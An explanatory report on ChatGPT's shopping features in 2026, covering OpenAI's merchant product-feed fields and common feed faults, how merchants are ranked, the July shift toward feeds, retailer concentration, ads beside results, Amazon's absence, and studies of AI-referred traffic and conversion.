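The code must stay the same when the price, picture or stock changes, and the merchant must never reuse it for another product. If Northline stopped making the mug and gave its code to a teapot, OpenAI's systems could treat the teapot as an updated mug.

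Optional fields cover details that shoppers often ask about, such as material, dimensions and return period. If Northline gives the mug's height, ChatGPT can use it when someone asks for a mug that fits under a coffee machine. Merchants can also send a product's average star rating and review count.

Another optional field holds the GTIN, the number under a product's barcode. Two shops may call the same lamp by different names, but its GTIN is the same, so it should help OpenAI recognize that they sell the same item. The last digit is calculated from the others, which helps catch typing errors.

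### Adding a sale price and a second size

Suppose Northline puts the mug on sale for $14 and introduces a 500 mL version, already sold out, at $22. The sale requires one more field. The second size requires its own row, and three fields on both rows connect the two sizes. The table omits fields that work as before.

| Field | Smaller mug | Larger mug |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | MUG-350-BLUE | MUG-500-BLUE |
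| `group_id` | MUG | MUG |
| `listing_has_variations` | true | true |
| `variant_dict` | size: 350 mL | size: 500 mL |
| `title` | Blue ceramic mug, 350 mL | Blue ceramic mug, 500 mL |
| `price` | 18.00 USD | 22.00 USD |
| `sale_price` | 14.00 USD | Left out |
| `availability` | in_stock | out_of_stock |

The shared group code marks the rows as versions of one product, and `variant_dict` records how they differ. ChatGPT can then treat them as one mug in two sizes, the smaller for $14 and the larger out of stock. If Northline leaves out the group code, OpenAI uses each row's `item_id` instead, and nothing links the two rows.

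Both rows must use the same name for the option. If one uses "size" and the other "capacity", they no longer describe a choice between two sizes. The larger mug also needs its own picture and, where possible, a link that opens the page with 500 mL already selected.

The sale price has to be lower than the regular price and in the same currency. If Northline enters a sale price of $18 or more, or one in euros, OpenAI ignores it and uses the regular price of $18.

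### Separate settings for search, checkout and ads

Each row can also carry three settings that control where OpenAI may use the product.

| Setting | If the merchant leaves it out | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Search | On | Whether the product can appear in ordinary results |
| Checkout | Off | Whether shoppers could buy it inside ChatGPT |
| Ads | Off, unless the merchant's feed has a different default | Whether OpenAI processes it for advertising |

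Turning off search also turns off checkout. The checkout setting does nothing unless OpenAI has separately enabled checkout for the merchant, which is unlikely now that Instant Checkout has ended. Ads are independent of search, so a merchant could presumably keep a product out of ordinary results and still advertise it.

Northline's mug has search on by default, but ChatGPT may never show it. Under the June terms, OpenAI doesn't have to use anything a merchant sends. The merchant guarantees that its prices and other information are correct and will stay correct. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over the merchant's data, while OpenAI limits its own liability to $1,000.

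### Common faults in a feed

OpenAI warns that it may not reject every invalid value when a merchant uploads a file, so a file can be accepted without an error and still produce a wrong listing.

| Fault | How OpenAI handles it | What a shopper may see |
|---|---|---|
| Stock status missing or not one of the permitted terms | Rejects the row | No listing for that version, or an old one |
| Sale price sent with a future start date | Ignores the date | The sale price before the sale starts |
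| Shipping charge left out | Treats the charge as unknown | No shipping charge, which does not mean free delivery |
| Larger mug sent with the smaller mug's picture or link | Does not correct it | The wrong mug |
| Condition left out for a used item | May treat the item as new | A used product presented as new |

The stock status must be one of five terms: `in_stock`, `out_of_stock`, `pre_order`, `backorder` or `unknown`. If a merchant writes "available" instead, OpenAI rejects the row, even if the rest is correct. A merchant that doesn't know whether an item is in stock can enter `unknown`, and OpenAI will accept the row without assuming that it is.

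ChatGPT could show a sale price before the sale starts or after it ends. If Northline uploads its $14 Black Friday price a week early, ChatGPT could show it immediately, even with the correct start date, while the shop still charges $18. The same mismatch can happen after the sale if Northline forgets to remove the sale price. Merchants therefore have to change the price in the feed when they change it in the shop.

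A merchant that offers free delivery has to enter a charge of zero. If Shop B leaves the field empty, the feed won't show that its $54 lamp ships free, and the lamp may look no better than Shop A's at $48. Even a correct charge may not appear, since OpenAI tells merchants to confirm that their connection supports displaying it.

OpenAI's renaming of fields can cause a less visible fault. The search setting used to be called `enable_search` and is now `is_eligible_search`. OpenAI accepts both, but if a row contains both, the old name takes priority. If a merchant tries to hide a product with the new setting while its software still sends the old one as "true", the product stays eligible for search. This could easily happen to merchants that rely on outside software. The feed manager Lengow announced the new names to its customers on 27 July, in its *ChatGPT* (2026), about two months after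 other companies began describing them.

If a merchant deletes a product's row from the file, OpenAI may keep the last version in ChatGPT for up to 14 days, so that a late or incomplete upload doesn't wipe out part of the catalog. To remove the product sooner, the merchant can keep the row and switch search off, which takes effect the next time OpenAI processes the file. It is unclear whether a rejected row counts as missing. If it does, a merchant that misspells the stock status could have its row rejected and leave an old price in ChatGPT for days.

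### What was different around the relaunch

Merchants that connected in March 2026 worked under stricter rules. The detailed account closest to that date is *OpenAI ACP Product Feed Spec* (Turner, 2026), which a company that sells feed software published on 25 May. The rules could have changed slightly in the two months between the relaunch and the article.

| Subject | Spring and summer 2026 | Latest rule |
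|---|---|---|
| Access | Application and approval (July) | Claimed business and verified identity (4 December) |
| Required fields | 15 (25 May) | 11 (24 November) |
| Search setting | Off unless the merchant switched it on (25 May) | On unless the merchant switches it off (24 November) |
| Sale dates | Optional start and end dates (25 May) | Dates have no effect (24 November) |
| Shipping details | Charge, handling time and transit time (25 May) | Charge only (24 November) |
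| Deleted rows | Removal by leaving the row out of the next full file (July) | Last version kept for up to 14 days (October) |
| Delivery of data | File upload, with API updates (25 May) | Manual upload, web address or SFTP (4 December) |

AdTribes' *Major Update* lists the same 15 required fields as Turner. By 5 November OpenAI required only the nine basic ones. The search and checkout settings, the seller's web address, the return policy and both country fields had become optional, but OpenAI made the country fields compulsory again by 24 November.

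Fewer required fields make it easier for a small shop to produce a valid feed. But a merchant that no longer has to link to its return policy may leave the link out, and shoppers then have to look for the policy on the merchant's site.

OpenAI has also dropped fields that would have helped it deliver on its plans. In March it said that ACP would eventually support local availability and estimated delivery times. In May the specification had fields for store pickup, regional prices and transit times, but by November it no longer supported them. OpenAI may intend to get this information another way, for example by letting ChatGPT check a merchant's live site. For now, an ordinary feed can't show whether a product is in stock at the shopper's nearest store.

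### Countries

A standard feed covers only the United States. Merchants have to fill in both country fields, but OpenAI treats the values in a standard upload as "US" whatever they enter. A Toronto shop that enters "CA" won't reach Canadian shoppers unless OpenAI has first confirmed that the shop's connection supports Canada. Besides the United States, the specification has codes only for Canada and Mexico.

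The December upload instructions are harder to interpret because they ask merchants to choose the countries and currencies in which they sell. OpenAI may be preparing to accept more countries, or the menu may offer only those it has approved for the merchant. Until OpenAI updates the specification, merchants elsewhere cannot be sure that a feed will reach their customers. Their products can still appear if ChatGPT finds them on the web.

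### Products OpenAI does not allow

OpenAI's product restrictions apply to listings in its shopping results however the product data reaches OpenAI. The bans in its *Commerce policies*, last updated on 29 September 2026, include illegal drugs, firearms, explosives, counterfeit goods, stolen goods, spyware, fake identity documents and pornography. OpenAI also excludes prescription medicines, gambling, tobacco, nicotine products, and drinks with more than 0.5% alcohol.

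Some of the other bans cover things that ordinary stores sell legally, including pepper spray, live animals, cruise tickets, cryptocurrency and in-game currency. Recalled products are also prohibited, as are those with a clear and serious safety hazard, especially for children.

The most surprising entry is supplements, including products marketed for weight loss, bodybuilding or other health effects. Under the September wording, many of the vitamin and protein supplements that sold best in Walmart's Instant Checkout trial would no longer qualify. It is unclear whether OpenAI already excluded supplements in March. Supplements aren't in the short summary of the rules in its July documentation, but OpenAI described that summary as incomplete.

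OpenAI also bans sales practices such as fake reviews, hidden fees, misleading refund policies and false claims about price or stock. It can remove a listing that breaks the rules or remove the merchant from ChatGPT altogether, and it reserves the right to remove listings or restrict merchants for any reason.

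## Which merchants appear and the role of advertising

When several merchants sell the same desk lamp, ChatGPT has to put one of them first, and many shoppers presumably look no further.

### How ChatGPT orders the merchants

OpenAI ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. It doesn't say how much each factor counts or define "quality", which could mean something such as a shop's customer ratings or its product data. A manufacturer's own shop could rank above a cheaper reseller. OpenAI also expects to personalize the order more over time, so two people looking at the same product may see different shops at the top.

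In spring 2025, ChatGPT still followed the order set by outside data providers, and could list a $54 lamp above the same lamp at $48. OpenAI was describing its own ranking factors by September 2025, so the change came before the March 2026 relaunch.

Price affects the order in which ChatGPT lists merchants, but doesn't determine it. *As ChatGPT Revamps Shopping, These Retailers Still Dominate* (Robinson, 2026) analyzed 21,000 shopping prompts that Evertune ran repeatedly in February and March. The first purchase link had the lowest price about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if three merchants with different prices were listed in random order. In the other 40%, a shopper who used the first link paid more than necessary, at least before shipping. Manufacturers didn't always come first either. For example, Bose could appear below another shop selling Bose headphones.

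How an offer's data reaches ChatGPT may affect its rank more than price does. In June 2026 Profound examined about a million merchant offers, of which more than 100,000 came from product feeds. About 99.9% of the feed offers ranked first. Profound took this as a sign that the richer data in a feed leads to a better rank.

A less flattering explanation is that listings built from feeds often contained only one merchant, which was first by default. Every feed offer in the sample also carried the "Best price" label, compared with 21% of offers from web pages, but it is unlikely that all the feed merchants were the cheapest. The sample left out the middle positions, where some feed offers may have appeared.

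### The shift toward feeds in July 2026

Until the summer, ChatGPT found most of its products through web search. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode*, published on 3 September, reports that the share of recommendations drawn from product feeds rose from 8.26% to 61.54% on 10 July. Profound runs its customers' prompts on ChatGPT every day and reads the source of each product from the network logs. It tracked about 1.75 million prompt runs in July and used half of them for the daily figures, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*.

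The share rose to about 7.45 times its earlier level, from 8.26% to 61.54%. Profound calls this a 6.5-fold increase, which is also correct if it refers only to the amount added (53.28 percentage points, or 6.45 times the starting share).

Profound also wrote that feeds overtook web search in August, which could fit the July date if it was comparing monthly averages. A share near 8% for the first nine days of July and near 62% for the other 22 would average about 46%, so August would be the first full month in which feeds led. By early September, their share was about 65%.

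The starting level is less certain. In its June analysis, Profound put the feed share at about 12% in a 30-day sample and about 20% in a larger dataset covering the previous six weeks. Those figures counted merchant offers, and a single product can have several. Even from 20%, the July jump would be about threefold in one day.

Profound compared the visibility of 687 customers on 7–9 July with their visibility on 10–12 July. It fell by at least a third for 450 of them (66%) and rose by at least a third for only 67 (10%). The number of different merchants in the results fell from 13,524 to 10,607.

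Profound estimates that Shopify accounted for about 35% of the feed results in July. It inferred this from how closely two daily series moved together, so the figure is rougher than the others. The estimate is consistent with OpenAI's arrangement with Shopify, which gives even tiny shops a way into ChatGPT. Etsy's catalog was also connected. Search Engine Journal noted in September that most other merchants had to use one of OpenAI's feed partners or join a waiting list for direct access. A shop that disappeared in July may therefore have been unable to return quickly.

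A brand without a feed can still appear through a merchant that sells its products. A lamp maker, for example, can appear if Target sells the lamp and includes it in Target's feed. Profound's warning that brands without a feed would miss 65% of recommendations therefore goes too far. It applies better to independent shops that sell the same products as the big chains.

Shoppers may also have lost some information. In June, 75% of offers from web pages included delivery details, compared with 4% of those from feeds. If that difference persisted after July, more listings now don't show a shipping charge, and the item with the lowest listed price is less likely to be the cheapest once shipping is added.

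### Whether GPT-5.6 caused the shift

Profound attributes the jump to GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released on 9 July and rolled out over the next 24 hours. Profound bases this on timing, since the feed share jumped the day after the release and no other event it found fits.

The shift was almost certainly real. Profound measured visibility by counting the product cards that pointed to each merchant's products, and those counts changed at the same time as the feed share. If OpenAI had only renamed something in the network logs, the feed share could have jumped without any change in what shoppers saw.

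Random variation can't explain it either. In earlier data, Profound found that prompts producing shopping results one day had an 83% chance of doing so the next. That variation can move a single merchant up or down, but chance should move roughly as many up as down, and in July almost seven merchants fell for every one that rose.

Profound also built a statistical model of the 517 merchants whose visibility changed by at least a third. The web listings each merchant lost and the feed listings it gained explained 83% of the variation. Most of that is arithmetic, because a merchant's visibility is roughly its web listings plus its feed listings. The model confirms that the switch to feeds moved merchants up and down, but it has no bearing on why ChatGPT switched, so it doesn't support the GPT-5.6 theory.

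The new model may have consulted the product catalog more often, or OpenAI may have changed the search system behind ChatGPT and timed the change to the launch for convenience. The second explanation is plausible because the feed share had already been growing for months. OpenAI had not confirmed a connection when Profound published its analysis. OpenAI's release notes list no shopping update for 9 or 10 July, but the company doesn't announce every change.

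The launch of GPT-5.6 and the shift from web search to feeds were very probably connected, but it is unclear whether the model itself was responsible. Running the same prompts on an older model on 10 July would have helped to settle this. If the older model had still relied on web search, GPT-5.6 would be the likely cause, but if it had also moved to feeds, the cause would be the search system the two models shared.

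### How few retailers share the results

Between 3 August and 1 November 2026, the public relations firm 5W ran 1,114 prompts in the United States about 31 times each, or 34,637 runs in total. The prompts covered cosmetics, skincare and makeup, baby gear and furniture, and golf equipment. *ChatGPT Shopping* (Torossian, 2026) reports that Ulta Beauty had 48.4% of the cosmetics results, Walmart 15.1%, Sephora 11.1% and Target 10.6%, a combined 85.2%.

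These figures, which 5W calls merchant share, are percentages of the shopping results in a category. Only 66.8% of the cosmetics runs and 43.4% of the golf equipment runs produced a shopping result, so the four's 85.2% share in cosmetics is not a share of all answers about cosmetics. The top three retailers held between 59.3% and 79.5% of the shopping results in every category.

Products were much less concentrated than shops. No product appeared in more than 12.1% of the shopping answers in any category, and 13 of the 50 most visible cosmetics products had fewer than 500 reviews. Little-known cosmetics can evidently appear often in ChatGPT's answers, though shoppers will probably buy them from Ulta.

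Both firms have an interest in these findings. Large, sudden changes are a reason to buy Profound's tracking software, and 5W sells communications services, including help with AI search. Torossian discloses that he is 5W's founder and chairman and that he publishes the site where his article appeared. 5W also used Profound's tools, so its study isn't an independent check on Profound.

Evertune sells a similar service, but its data comes from a separate system. In Robinson's analysis, Walmart appeared in 83.3% of the responses that included shopping features, eBay in 75%, Target in 63% and Best Buy, in fourth place, in 32.1%. These percentages look far higher than 5W's because they measure the share of answers in which each merchant appears. If each of 100 answers has four purchase links and Walmart has one link in 80 of those answers, Walmart appears in 80% of the answers but has 20% of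 the links.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of the leading retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | February and March 2026 | Purchase links for beauty and personal care | Top five: 40.9% |
| Profound | Before 10 July 2026 | References to merchants, all categories | Top ten: 22.5% |
| Profound | From 10 July 2026 | References to merchants, all categories | Top ten: 41.8% |
| Torossian | August to November 2026 | Shopping results for cosmetics | Top four: 85.2% |

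Only Profound's two figures are directly comparable, and they show the leading merchants' share nearly doubling. The gap between Robinson's 40.9% and Torossian's 85.2% also suggests an increase, but the two firms used different prompts and counted different things. Robinson also found that before the shift, the top five retailers' share of links varied widely by category, from 47% in electronics to 17.4% in luxury goods.

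Ulta was already ahead of Sephora months before the July shift, so feeds can't fully explain its lead. Digiday's *Ulta, Best Buy and Adidas dominate AI holiday shopping mentions* reported, from Profound's data for late 2025, that Ulta appeared in 85.9% of relevant beauty results and Sephora in 45%. Articles about Black Friday deals may have raised both figures.

All these counts come from companies that sell marketing services. Two separate systems put a few large chains at the top, which makes the general pattern credible. The exact shares are less reliable, because each firm chose its own prompts and ordinary shoppers may ask for different things.

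### How ads appear beside the results

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, six weeks before the relaunch. Ads appear below ChatGPT's response and are labeled as sponsored. Someone who asks for a desk lamp may see a row of listings, some explanatory text and then an ad for another lamp.

| | Product listing | Ad |
|---|---|---|
| Place | In the response | Below the response |
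| How OpenAI chooses it | Relevance to the request, using product data | Expected relevance and results, and the advertiser's bid |
| Payment to OpenAI | None for the position | Usually per click or per view |
| Who can see it | Users on all individual plans | Adults on Free and Go, and some people who are not signed in |

Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages and less access to tools such as image generation. Temporary chats have no ads. Turning off personalization stops OpenAI from using past chats to choose ads, but the ads still appear.

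By August, OpenAI had launched ads in ChatGPT in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In late October, it told advertisers that ads were live in 26 more countries (Schwartz, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*, 2026). It is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

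At first, retailers had to build their ads one product at a time. In May, OpenAI let them generate ads from a product catalog. Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* reported that the same catalog could now support both ordinary results and ads. Merchants control each use with separate search and ads settings in the feed.

As of August, a retailer could allow its search feed to supply ads, but a feed uploaded through Ads Manager, OpenAI's tool for advertisers, supplied only ads. According to OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds*, products in an Ads Manager feed would not appear in ordinary conversations during the test, though OpenAI might allow this later. A retailer therefore couldn't get a product into the ordinary results just by starting an ad campaign.

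Ads made from a product feed can show a picture, title, star rating and price, much like an ordinary listing. Shoppers can tell them apart mainly by the ad's label and its position below the response, both of which are easy to miss on a phone.

### Whether ads could influence the results

OpenAI says on its shopping help page that "product results are not ads". According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI stated on the page in September that ChatGPT selected products independently and that the products were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By December OpenAI had removed the sentence about partnerships.

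The old sentence had become hard to defend because Shopify's partnership with OpenAI puts Shopify merchants' products in the catalog that ChatGPT now uses most. The partnership therefore affects which products appear even if no one pays for ranking, so the sentence's removal isn't evidence that OpenAI sells positions. But OpenAI's current statement covers only ads and doesn't address how other business relationships might affect the results.

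Concern about mixing product recommendations with advertising predates ChatGPT's ads. Startup Daily's *Now you're hallucinating* described a backlash from users who had seen what looked like promotions in ChatGPT, which OpenAI insisted were not ads. It argued that people were struggling to tell "integrations" from paid placements because ChatGPT was combining product discovery, recommendations and purchases.

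OpenAI's financial interest has become clearer since then. Search Engine Land observed that the company was moving from taking a cut of sales to competing for the advertising budgets that retailers spend on Amazon and Meta. Under Instant Checkout, a Shopify merchant would have paid OpenAI $2.16 on the sale of a $54 lamp. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. The actual charge may be lower, but one click could earn OpenAI more than the lamp sale would have, even if the visitor buys nothing.

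OpenAI earns nothing when someone clicks an ordinary listing, so it has a reason to make ads more prominent or ordinary results less useful, and to keep its biggest advertisers happy. It also has a reason to keep its recommendations trustworthy, because shoppers who stop trusting them may stop asking for them.

OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads on the user's screen. In March OpenAI added that its ad test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Trust is a poor measure of independence, because shoppers can't tell when a list of products is slightly biased.

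Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by sending the same prompts from Free and Plus accounts at the same time and checking whether advertisers' products appear more often in the Free results. This test would miss a bias that affected both plans, and a difference in results could also come from the plans using different models.

A better test would have retailers switch their ads on and off at random times while someone recorded how often their products appeared in ordinary results. Suppose the advertisers' products appear in 12% of answers when the ads are off and 15% when they are on, while similar retailers without ads go from 12% to 14% on the same dates. Two of the three percentage points would then reflect a general change, leaving one as the apparent effect of advertising. The comparison retailers would need feeds too, because otherwise an advantage from having a feed could look like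 an effect of buying ads.

No one seems to have published a test of whether ads influence ChatGPT's shopping results. Profound, Evertune and similar companies already collect most of the necessary data, and their customers include retailers that could take part. For now, the main evidence that ads do not influence results is OpenAI's statement that the two run on separate systems.

### Amazon's place in ChatGPT

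Offers from Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, are mostly or entirely missing from ChatGPT's ordinary listings. Amazon has blocked several of OpenAI's crawlers (programs that collect web pages), including those for live browsing and search. Isa Fulford of OpenAI told reporters in November 2025 that ChatGPT would not access sites that refused permission, according to Modern Retail (2025).

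Amazon also stopped sending its products to Google Shopping in 2025. This removed another way for them to reach ChatGPT, whose listings closely matched Google's shopping results before the July shift. Amazon was not among the ten most frequent retailers in Robinson's March data, although the tenth appeared in only 13.8% of shopping responses.

Amazon's motive is probably advertising. Modern Retail reported that the company earns about $56 billion a year from ads. That business depends on people browsing Amazon's own pages. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also complained that outside shopping agents get prices wrong and lack customers' purchase histories (EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*).

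Amazon pays to appear below the listings. In June 2026 the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot of a search for coffee machines, with an Amazon ad for highly rated kitchenware below several products listed by ChatGPT. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *亚马逊在ChatGPT投广告引流，却严防AI抓取自家商品数据* (2026) that the ads lead to Amazon's own store. Amazon was the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT through the spring and summer, according to *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026).

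Amazon bought ads but did not appear in the ordinary results, which suggests that buying ads is not enough to get a merchant listed there. This is only weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that advertising doesn't influence those results, because Amazon withholds the data that ChatGPT would need to list its offers.

In September Amazon also began selling ChatGPT ads to other companies. *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) describes a US trial in which advertisers buy the ads through Amazon DSP, Amazon's system for placing ads on other companies' sites and apps. OpenAI still decides which ad appears and when.

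Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and Forrester speculated that an Amazon "Buy" button might replace Instant Checkout. There is no sign of one so far, and Amazon's moves to keep OpenAI's shopping agents out of its store make one seem less likely.

In December 2026, Amazon most likely appears in ChatGPT as an advertiser and rarely, if ever, as a merchant in the ordinary listings. As a result, Plus subscribers are less likely to see an Amazon offer than people who use ChatGPT for free. Products that Amazon makes, such as Kindle readers, can still appear in the listings if another retailer sells them.

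## What traffic and sales data show

People choose products in ChatGPT and then buy them from merchants, but the purchases merchants can trace to ChatGPT are a very small share of online retail.

Headlines about ChatGPT shopping often confuse four measures. Shopping questions measure how often people ask ChatGPT about products. Visits are clicks from ChatGPT to a merchant. The conversion rate, in the studies below, is the share of those visits that end in a purchase. Total sales are the money merchants receive from those purchases.

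A site that sends a shop few visitors can bring in little money even if those visitors convert very well. For example, Shop B might get 100,000 visits a month from search engines and only 500 from ChatGPT.

| | Search engines | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 100,000 | 500 |
| Conversion rate | 2% | 3% |
| Orders | 2,000 | 15 |
| Average order | $50 | $57 |
| Sales | $100,000 | $855 |

In this invented case, visitors from ChatGPT are 50% more likely to buy and spend 14% more per order, but they account for less than 1% of sales. Shop B would gain 15 orders if ChatGPT sent twice as many visitors, or if search visits rose by 0.75%.

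### Questions and visits

About 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products that people can buy, according to 2025 research cited in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026). That is many conversations given how many people use ChatGPT, though some users were presumably just curious. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure.

ChatGPT sent US online shops 20.5 million visits in the first quarter of 2026, 210.5% more than a year earlier. These figures come from EMARKETER's *AI assistants are strong referral traffic drivers and paths to purchase*, which used data from the market research company Grips Intelligence. The article also cites a Comscore estimate that AI tools account for 3.3% of the time Americans spend discovering things online.

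Most companies report "AI traffic", which combines visits from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and similar tools. These figures still mostly reflect ChatGPT, but less than they used to. Grips found that ChatGPT accounted for 92.2% of AI traffic to online shops. BrightEdge, a search analytics company that counts visits to many kinds of website, found that ChatGPT's share fell from 89.2% to 81.4% in the first quarter, according to Shopifreaks' *Gemini gained more users in Q1* (2026).

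### Shopify's comparison with search

The best-known finding of 2026 comes from Shopify's *AI-referred shoppers convert better and spend more*, published on 11 May. Visitors from AI tools converted at a rate nearly 50% higher than visitors from organic (unpaid) search results, and their orders were 14% larger on average. If both figures describe the same visits, the average AI visit brought in about 70% more revenue than the average visit from organic search.

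The data cover Shopify stores from January to March 2026, but Shopify did not disclose how many stores were included. It combined ChatGPT with Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and similar tools, so there is no separate result for ChatGPT. It counted visits from Google's AI Overviews as organic search.

Shopify compared only visits that began on a product page, which included more than half of AI visits but only about 20% of visits from organic search. This restriction makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because someone who lands on the page for a particular lamp is closer to buying than someone who lands on a page of 200 lamps. AI visitors did better in 23 of 25 product categories, so a few unusual categories can't explain the result.

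Shopify also reported that organic search still sent its merchants more visits than all the AI tools it tracked combined. The company sells merchants a way to appear in ChatGPT and other assistants, and it used the post to urge them to act early. It therefore had a reason to emphasize conversion over volume.

### The study of 973 online shops

Kaiser and Schulze measured ChatGPT separately and described their method in much more detail. Their study covers 973 websites with combined revenue of more than $20 billion, from August 2024 to July 2025. That period was before the relaunch, so the study provides a baseline but can't show how the March version performed.

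The researchers used the shops' Google Analytics accounts, which record how each visitor arrived and whether they bought anything. Their main analysis covers the last six months. In the table, revenue per visit is total revenue divided by total visits. The last column adjusts for differences between websites, devices and months.

| How the visitor arrived | Visits (millions) | Revenue per visit | Likelihood of buying, compared with ChatGPT |
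|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.1 | $1.47 | – |
| Organic search | 1,427.3 | $1.82 | 13% higher |
| Links on other websites | 353.5 | $1.71 | 24% higher |
| Email | 215.9 | $2.38 | 32% higher |
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 1,269.6 | $2.12 | 33% higher |
| Search ads | 1,530.0 | $2.09 | 45% higher |
| Affiliate links, which earn the linking site a commission | 42.5 | $3.59 | 86% higher |
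| Social media ads | 337.5 | $0.43 | 53% lower |

ChatGPT beat only social media ads. With the same adjustments, a visit from organic search was worth about $1.01 more than one from ChatGPT. The gap in conversion was less certain because it was not statistically significant in five of the researchers' alternative analyses, including one limited to the last three months and one that added traffic from ChatGPT's mobile app.

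The difference in volume was far larger. A year after ChatGPT began linking to shops, less than 0.2% of all visits came from AI tools. Over the full 12 months, visitors from ChatGPT spent about $7 million of the $20.6 billion, or roughly $1 in every $3,000. Schulze said in ResponseSource's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* that the findings "contradict the idea that ChatGPT has already transformed online shopping".

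ChatGPT's share of visits was 4.6 times as high on websites in complex product categories as on those in simple ones. On the complex-category websites, visitors from ChatGPT also converted at a higher rate than those from organic search, email, direct traffic and links on other sites. The researchers think a chatbot's help is more valuable when there is a lot of information to compare.

The categories are a poor match for ordinary shopping, so the result is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is more useful for laptops than for lamps. The complex group included heavy industry, vehicles, finance and legal services, while the simple group included news, sports and entertainment. Three language models sorted the categories, and a "purchase" on a finance site may be very different from one on a sports site.

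Kaiser works for Grips, which supplied the data for free. The Grips visit counts that EMARKETER published are therefore not an independent check on the study.

### Why the two results differ

Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT converted at a slightly lower rate than visitors from organic search. Shopify found that visitors referred by AI converted at a much higher rate than those from organic search, which does not necessarily contradict Kaiser and Schulze's finding.

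The biggest reason these findings differ is probably when the data were collected. Adobe, whose analytics software many large retailers use, has compared visitors from AI services with all other visitors for several years. The AI visitors converted 38% worse in March 2025 and 42% better in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026). Kaiser and Schulze also saw ChatGPT's conversion rate rise during their study. Three of their four projections kept it below organic search for another year, so either it improved faster than they expected or the later figures measure something different.

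The comparison also depends on which search visitors are counted. Many people who type a shop's name into Google already plan to buy there, and they often land on its home page. Shopify counted only visits that began on product pages, so it probably left out many of these visitors, which would make organic search look weaker. Another comparison, cited by EMARKETER, supports this explanation. Visibility Labs found that ChatGPT's visitors converted 31% better in 2025 than visitors from "non-branded" searches, which don't include the shop's name. Kaiser and Schulze used all organic searches and got the opposite result for much of the same year.

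The mix of shops could matter too. Kaiser and Schulze adjusted for the website, in effect comparing visitors to the same shop, but Shopify described no such adjustment. If AI tools send a larger share of their visitors to shops with high conversion rates, the combined rate for AI visitors will look high even if they are no more likely than other visitors to buy at any one shop.

The studies disagree less about order size. Kaiser and Schulze found no clear difference between orders from ChatGPT and those from organic search, and ChatGPT's average order shrank over the year. Shopify's 14% figure may differ because of the merchants it covers or because its data is more recent.

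### The 2026 holiday season

Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). AI tools sent 91% more visits to US retail sites than a year earlier. These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% more likely on Cyber Monday 2025. They also brought in 103% more revenue per visit.

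Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when someone clicks a link in an AI chat service or browser, and it doesn't report ChatGPT separately. Its comparison group includes social media, email and paid search, so Adobe's 72% is not comparable with Shopify's 50%, which is measured against organic search alone. Adobe also doesn't say whether AI traffic includes clicks on ads. ChatGPT had no ads in November 2025, so ad clicks could account for some of the increase.

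Dividing the revenue figure by the conversion figure (2.03 by 1.72) suggests that AI visitors' orders were about 18% larger. For September, however, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AI visitors converted 90% better but brought in only 83% more revenue per visit, which implies that their orders were slightly smaller than other visitors'.

Growth in visits is still fast at 91%, but it has slowed sharply. Adobe's *Holiday Shopping Season Drove a Record $257.8 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic rose 693.4% in the 2025 holiday season. Growth normally slows as a source of visits gets bigger.

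Adobe reported the shares of Cyber Monday revenue that came from social media (4.5%) and paid search (31.5%), but not the share from AI tools. If AI tools had sent 1% of visits, which is a guess, the 103% revenue figure would put them at about 2% of sales, or some $310 million. Without the actual share of visits, the 103% figure can't show whether AI mattered to retailers' total sales.

Shopify's merchants sold more than $18 billion of goods over the Black Friday weekend, 24% more than the year before, according to Nichols (2026) in *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales*. Orders from AI tools were 6.6 times the previous year's, according to Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026), and the share placed by new buyers was about twice as high as for orders from other sources.

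Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, gave a lower figure of 3.3 times growth since the last Black Friday. This may be Shopify's third-quarter figure described differently, since Rijo (2026), in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*, reported the same multiple for July to September. Ehsan also pointed out that nobody had put a dollar figure on these sales. Rijo called them "a trickle" beside the $119.1 billion that Shopify's merchants sold that quarter.

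Salesforce, which runs online stores for many large brands, reported a 67% rise in US AI traffic, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The difference from Adobe's 91% is unsurprising because the two companies have different customers and Salesforce released its figure before Cyber Monday.

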